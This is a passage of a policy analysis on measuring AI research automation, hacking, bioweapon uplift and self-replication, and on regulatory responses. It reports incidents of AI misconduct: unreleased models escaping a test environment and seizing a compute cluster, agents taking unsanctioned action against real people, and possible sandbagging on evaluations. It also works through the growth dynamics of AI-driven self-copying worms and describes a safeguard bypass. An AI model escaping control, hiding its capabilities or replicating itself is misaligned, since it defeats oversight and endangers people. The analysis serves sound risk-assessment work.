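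Those are what one would want for estimating r. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI closely, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

There are smaller reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. None of this suggests that the result is wrong, but a government acting on it would be relying unusually heavily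 on METR's judgment.

Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, done before the assessment, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, according to IFP. This may be partly because Epoch tests publicly available models. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. If so, an indicator based on released models will lag behind actual progress, and a regulator needs the legal power to test the models companies run internally.

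### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains step by step. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Genewein and colleagues report growth rates at which compute contributes 2 doublings a year and software 1.6 to 2.6. Doubling the total rate would require software to improve about 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast as before, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

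Cotra then accounts for experiments. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in software. She widens the software range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which gives a labour speedup of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore arrives at about 10, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. An uplift of 10 in this sense is worth more than ten times the staff, because each researcher does ten days of work in a day, while a larger team can't divide its work perfectly.

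This result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour had a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5, a threefold speedup in software would need an uplift of about 5, not 9.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but self-reports deserve some suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weak point was a staff survey, which had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

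Another check is to measure output. Anthropic says its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. This doesn't mean they do 8 times as much research, since coding is only part of the job and people write more code when coding takes less effort. Kwa (2026), also at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The estimated uplift from coding agents was above 2 in every model. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

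An uplift of more than 2 therefore looks fairly likely, and an uplift of 10 is possible. The headcount that Alfour proposed in Ottawa would not show an uplift of either size.

### Anthropic's threshold

According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more compute or other inputs.

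In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. The company's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private версion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

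In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A rule that counted only observed acceleration due to AI might not have applied yet. METR's central figure of 1.9 is slightly under 2, and if AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. Cotra reads the policy and METR's report differently and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the line. The error range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the question.

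Counting expectations is a sensible way to gain lead time, but it makes the timing depend on the company's own forecast. A regulator that copied the rule would have to specify whose forecast counts and who can see the data behind it.

### Does it have other uses?

Both skills that IFP lists for automated AI research have legitimate uses, even though this research looked like the clearest case of a precursor with little legitimate use of its own. Programming has a vast market, and any laboratory would want an AI scientist to have research taste, which means deciding which experiments are worth trying.

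Results that advance AI research also have other uses. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic operation of neural networks. Engineers also multiply matrices when they simulate bridges. Cheaper training helps companies build stronger models and hospitals build small ones for reading scans.

Automated AI research can serve safety as well as capabilities. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of 5 to 7 days improved it by 23%. A rule against AI doing AI research would also stop this kind of work, some of which might be needed to make stronger systems safe.

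So the claim is true only of the closed loop, and a rule has to be worded to identify that loop. In 2024, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, an international group of scientists proposed a red line against AI that improves itself or other AI systems unless people explicitly approve and take part. Read literally, this red line would cover a bank whose coding agent retrains a fraud detector overnight. Adding a limit on scale, such as the compute used or how close the model is to the frontier, would exclude the bank, but the limit would become less effective as software efficiency improved.

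The closed loop is also commercially valuable to the companies that would have to give it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Developers will therefore strongly resist a halt, even if wrongly halting the loop would do little harm to the rest of the economy, at least at first.

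### Prohibition and speed limits

The most direct response is to ban the activity. Leahy and Alfour want governments to prohibit research programmes that aim at superintelligence, and a British bill would make automating AI research an offence. The AI Futures Project would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious while the two countries negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume at the slowest pace that avoided losing to China. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also called for a pause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports his warning that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

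Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

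Anthropic has adopted a small version of such a limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

This design handles the dual-use problem rather well, because it restricts one use of a model and leaves customers free to use it for everything else. The length of the wait is harder to defend. If automated research took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow 4 to 6. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes for the sake of argument that only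 six more generations follow once the loop takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and he wants the company to stop. Even during the longer wait, the previous model could continue the research.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland expects that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic speed limit wouldn't be enough. A wait of a few months per model could provide a useful share of the time needed if Amodei is right about the science, but very little if Lifland is right and China doesn't also slow down.

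### Pacing

In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks. They did not say when to use that option.

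IFP found empirical support for the claim of rapid progress towards automation, and noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It found the other two claims hard to measure, and criticized "pacing" as vague enough to cover many different policies. In IFP's own version, the government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute into either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

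The conditional form has a political advantage because someone who thinks fast automation is impossible can accept a threshold they never expect anyone to reach. It also has little downside if the fears turn out to be wrong. IFP stresses that under a paced regime AI might still improve much faster than it does today, which will reassure companies and alarm anyone who thinks the current pace is already too fast.

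IFP doesn't specify the numbers, and Anthropic's experience suggests how difficult that would be. Anthropic has better data than anyone else, yet it spent months unsure whether it had passed a factor of 2. A fast loop would also leave little time between the "if" and the "then", and incentives act slowly. This may be why most of IFP's 23 recommendations concern preparation, such as public reporting on research automation, technology to verify what data centres are doing, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

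### The four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes measures short of a pause and is more specific than the letter. At the two-day workshop that produced it, 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds and on what developers should have in place before reaching each one.

The paper's Threshold One comes when AI agents do most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A developer has reached it if giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and shouldn't rely on AI to judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse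 compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

Anthropic has probably passed this threshold. Losing half of the staff would cut research labour by at most half, and losing the agents would cut it by more than that if their uplift is above 2. Kwa's models all give an uplift above 2, and on Cotra's estimate of 10, the cut would be 90%. The concern about compute is no longer hypothetical, since IFP reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters.

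Threshold Two comes when agents can rapidly improve AI, for instance within a year, to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute frontier developers use for training and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before this point, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Their security should be good enough to stop well-resourced thieves and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software. According to the paper, AI may never reach this threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

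These safeguards would help people notice what the loop was doing and keep copies from spreading, which would preserve the option of stopping it later, but they wouldn't slow it down. Disclosure to governments would also partly solve the problem with METR's assessment, because officials could see evidence that a company has good reasons to hide from its competitors.

The paper calls its thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action, and no one is required to follow them. It warns that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and that security against the most capable attackers would take years of work beyond what leading companies do now. A developer that waited for clear signs of Threshold Two before starting work on security would almost certainly finish too late.

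## Experiments on hacking, weapons assistance and self-replication

AI developers have to secure their computers against their own models as well as against thieves, so it matters how well those models can hack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some tests are short tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. Others are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to work through without help.

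For the short tasks, AISI calculates a time horizon much as METR does for programming, using a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. For a government that needs 12 months to respond, this revision alone would lower the trigger from 35% to 17% of the danger level.

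Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and were almost too capable for the test to measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), because without a limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. A regulator with a 20-hour trigger could not have used these tasks to tell whether a model had crossed it.

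### Breaking into a network

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The improvement came without a new model release, so a law requiring tests only at release would have missed it. But neither network had active defences, and the attacker started with some internal access.

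AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to find its own way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

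| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released (2026) | July | September | November |
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate on this network could be lower than 100%. If the rate were below 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would have been less than 5%. The difference between 78% and 100% would matter little to an attacker who could try again for $168. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

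How the models got in may matter more than the score. According to AISI, both versions of Astra treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error by AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no passwords.

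That mistake makes the result weaker evidence about criminal hacking, because criminals usually have to get in from outside. It matters less for whether an AI could escape its developer's control. A model running on its developer's own servers is already inside, so starting with some internal access is fairly realistic. The missing security team is a bigger gap in the evidence, since a developer can monitor its own network closely. The tests themselves can also go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026 agents in a routine evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

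Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at this level, and AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating.

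Results on real software are more mixed. A perfect score on one public benchmark, which uses known flaws, might partly reflect answers the model had seen in training. OpenAI therefore built a private test from recently disclosed flaws, and GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside security company's test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success rates rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

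Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This could be chance, or it could mean that tasks don't get harder for AI in the same order as they do for people. If so, a threshold based on human difficulty could take effect too late, because a model might be able to do something dangerous before it can do something people find easier.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the argument that the dangers of Mythos Preview were exaggerated. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it spent over $100 million on an initiative to secure critical software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a fair criticism of the idea that Mythos was unique, but it is little reason to think that such hacking skill is less dangerous.

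### What defenders gain

The same models can help repair software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

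Ordinary testing tries some inputs and looks for crashes, whereas a proof covers every input within its scope. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system. Many of Claude's results are much narrower than the seL4 proof, which covers a whole kernel. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Still, 123 libraries is far more than anyone would have verified by hand.

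It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. A proof can remove a whole class of flaws for good, while an attack works only until somebody fixes the flaw. But an attacker needs only one way in, which may be a weak password or a badly configured server that no proof about a software library would rule out. Defenders also have to install the repaired software, and many organisations are slow to do so.

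Timing could therefore decide who benefits. Defenders who get a strong model a few months before everyone else can fix many of the flaws it finds before attackers can look for them. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers first and then widen access for defensive use, and Anthropic likewise restricted the release of Mythos Preview. The British government has been trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because tests in artificial environments offer only limited understanding, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026).

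### A trial in a real laboratory

A hacking test can run entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon takes skilled manual work. A model that answers exam questions very well might therefore be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work, in the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind.

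Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them any techniques, so they had to find out for themselves what to do and which materials to ask for.

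Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task when the analysis included all participants.

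With only nine successes in total, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time.

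Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI lowered the chance of success or raised it substantially, but it makes a tenfold increase look very unlikely for these models and users.

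Participants' experience helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching somebody do it. The models often made mistakes on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a beginner may not notice them. People in the AI group also became less convinced over time that the models were helping them.

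### What the trial can't show

The trial provides little evidence about what an expert could do with the same models. An expert can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and so might gain more than a novice did, but an expert also needs less help. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger. Expert use is arguably more worrying, because attackers who already have some relevant knowledge are the most likely to succeed.

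The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Most of the models in it came out in mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial was more than halfway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools and more experienced users could change it. Real attacks would also be harder than the trial, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire the materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

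*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reached a very different result on tasks done at a computer. Novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four sets of questions they beat experts who didn't use AI. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. The two studies are compatible if AI is good at supplying knowledge and much worse at teaching manual skills. This gap could shrink if, for instance, models could monitor a user's work through a camera or laboratory robots did more of the handling.

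Developers rate newer models as dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests. He doubts it deserves the Critical rating, but he isn't confident, because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Such a model might deliberately perform badly, and low scores would then be poor evidence of safety.

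Laboratory trials would be harder to game, since they measure what people achieve, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended and nearly eight months after it began. If capabilities double every four months, the models they tested were about two doublings out of date by then. A regulator could use such trials to measure how much written tests exaggerate the danger, and then rely on the faster written tests to decide when to act.

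### Self-replication

An AI system self-replicates if it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks from AISI researchers, divided this ability into obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copies running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the models struggled to pass identity checks when buying computing power and to set up copies that keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the five was a credible threat.

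A model that can break into computers can get computing power without buying it. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a later experiment, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, in which researchers built a self-copying program in a test environment. The program used an AI model to plan each break-in and ran that model on the machines it had already taken over. The model was an openly available one from 2025, small enough to run on a single chip, so no company could cut off access to it.

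The program found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37% per target. At that rate, the number of copies would tend to grow if each copy attacked three suitable machines, producing 1.1 new copies on average, but the program would tend to die out if each attacked only two, producing 0.7.

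Hacking skill contributes to the first two of those rates, and the rate for exploitation was the lowest. If a better model raised it from 53% to 90% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise from 37% to 63%, and the number of copies would grow if each one attacked just two targets. The last stage was easier partly because the researchers had given the program ready-made tools for copying itself. So better hacking alone can turn a shrinking population of copies into a growing one, even if nobody has tried to improve the system's ability to replicate.

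Self-replication comes closer than hacking to indicating a point of no return because it affects whether people can undo what has happened. After an ordinary break-in, the owner can disconnect the machine, repair the flaw and restore the data. The developer of the model that the attacker used can also withdraw it, if the developer controls the only copies. If a model's copies multiply faster than defenders can remove them, shutting down any single machine achieves little. The kill switch that Alfour proposed for every data centre would also have to reach copies whose location nobody knew.

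That is still far from making superintelligence impossible to prevent. Ordinary computer worms have spread for decades, and people have contained them by fixing the flaws they exploited. A model small enough to run on one chip is also far weaker than the best models. A stronger one would probably need many chips working together, which fewer machines could provide, and large groups of chips are easier to find. Openly released models already can't be recalled, whether or not they can copy themselves.

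The danger would be much greater if the copies could also do AI research and so keep up with improving defences. More efficient software would increase it further by letting stronger models run on fewer chips. A regulator should therefore assess replication together with automated research and the hardware a model needs. A high replication score is mainly a security problem when the model is small and weak, but for a model near the frontier it would be a good reason to halt the model's use until the developer had shown that it could contain it.

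### Can developers remove a dangerous skill?

If developers could remove hacking or weapons knowledge from a model and keep everything else, regulators wouldn't have to choose between useful models and safe ones. The simplest method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. A British bill would legally require some filtering.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

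The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. That could matter in an attack with many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90.5% of the time would complete a ten-step attack 37% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that succeeds at each step 81% of the time. But real attackers can retry a step that fails, which removes most of this difference. Moonshot also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could train it further on the missing material.

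The evidence for biology is more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. These models did much worse on questions about such threats, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

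This kind of resistance is especially valuable for openly released models, because their developers can't monitor users or refuse requests. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. A capable model with internet access might find much of the missing material, so filtering would work better for knowledge that is secret or hard to find than for anything in a public library.

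Later work has tested how precise and how durable filtering can be. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reported a 33% reduction in a model's performance on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with little effect on its other abilities. The 33% is measured relative to random guessing, which would score 25%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. It knew little about these weapons to begin with, so the result may not carry over to a model that knows a lot.

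*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which spares more of the harmless text. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the compute. This weakens the objection that large models will infer whatever was removed.

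Frontier models would make up a factor of 7,000 in about three years if the factor stayed the same, because the growth rates for compute and software efficiency in Genewein and colleagues' report multiply to between 12 and 24 times a year. But the factor might well grow with the models, as it did in the experiment. Filtering can also make a model less useful, since a model without the medical knowledge removed in the experiment would be no use to a doctor.

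### Why general skills are harder to remove

Filtering works best on facts that a model couldn't easily work out for itself. Much of what matters about a dangerous microbe is like this, because somebody had to discover it in a laboratory. A model that has never read the results can't deduce them from unrelated text, however intelligent it is. It would have to run experiments or find a source.

Hacking depends much more on reasoning. To find a flaw, a model reads a program, works out what the program is supposed to do, looks for a case where it does something else and tests that guess. A programmer does the same when fixing a bug. If a developer removes every description of an attack from the training data but trains the model to debug software, the model can still learn most of what it needs for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view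 that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. The Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy fits this explanation, since they did new research and didn't just apply known techniques.

A filter strict enough to remove such a skill would also have to remove much of the model's programming ability, and few customers would want the resulting model. The same is true of self-replication, which relies on hacking and on the ordinary work of installing and running software. It is probably even more true of automated AI research, where the dangerous skill and the commercial one are almost the same.

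A similar problem arises in biology. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, a routine technique in medical research, so a filter for weapons material would not remove that knowledge. Filtering could stop a model from supplying the rarest and most dangerous facts, but the model could still make a beginner somewhat better at laboratory work.

Filtering a skill out of one model's training data also does little good if attackers can get that skill from a model whose developer doesn't filter. AISI found that openly available models' lag behind the frontier in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, although that finding covers the period before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A filtering rule would need to cover every developer whose model is capable enough to be dangerous, including developers in other countries.

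For hacking, controls on access look more promising than filtering. A company that runs its own model can check who is using it, let security teams do things that it refuses to strangers, and cut off users who misbehave. None of this works once the weights are public. A regulator who wanted to keep these controls available would therefore have to decide before release whether a model's weights may be made public, using tests that have recently underestimated how quickly models improve.

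## What companies and governments did when such capabilities appeared

In 2026, companies and the American government restricted frontier models more because of their hacking abilities than because of weapons knowledge or automated research. Anthropic went first, announcing on 7 April that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would use them less carefully, so the partners had limited time.

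Finding flaws was the easy part. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* notes that this was more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version.

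Unlike Mozilla, many open-source projects have no paid engineers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. It could confirm fixes for only 97, or 6%. The programme was then about 45 days old, so at that pace the maintainers would need nearly two more years to fix the rest. The true pace may be faster, since many reports had probably just arrived. But if openly available models catch up in six months, maintainers working at the pace of those first 45 days would have fixed only about a quarter of the flaws by then.

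Security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes strange. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he criticized Anthropic for withholding the details and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, holding Mythos back gave defenders less time than Anthropic thought, because attackers could do similar work with models already on sale.

### A voluntary review, then a compulsory licence

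On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme, each of which must meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On the same day President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can pick those partners together with officials.

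A scrapped draft of the order included a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Thirty days is also short for repairs, since at the open-source maintainers' pace it would be enough to fix about 65 of the 1,596 flaws.

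The order gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme, but Anthropic released its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after seven days. Both are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but its requests pass through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what looks like help with an attack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who slightly fooled them would usually still get nothing dangerous.

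On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The administration wanted the model locked down for a few weeks while it strengthened the government's defences.

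Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The American defenders who had Mythos 5 therefore lost it too, although Anthropic's weaker models stayed available. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

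According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the alarm arose because researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including a Chinese model with public weights, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

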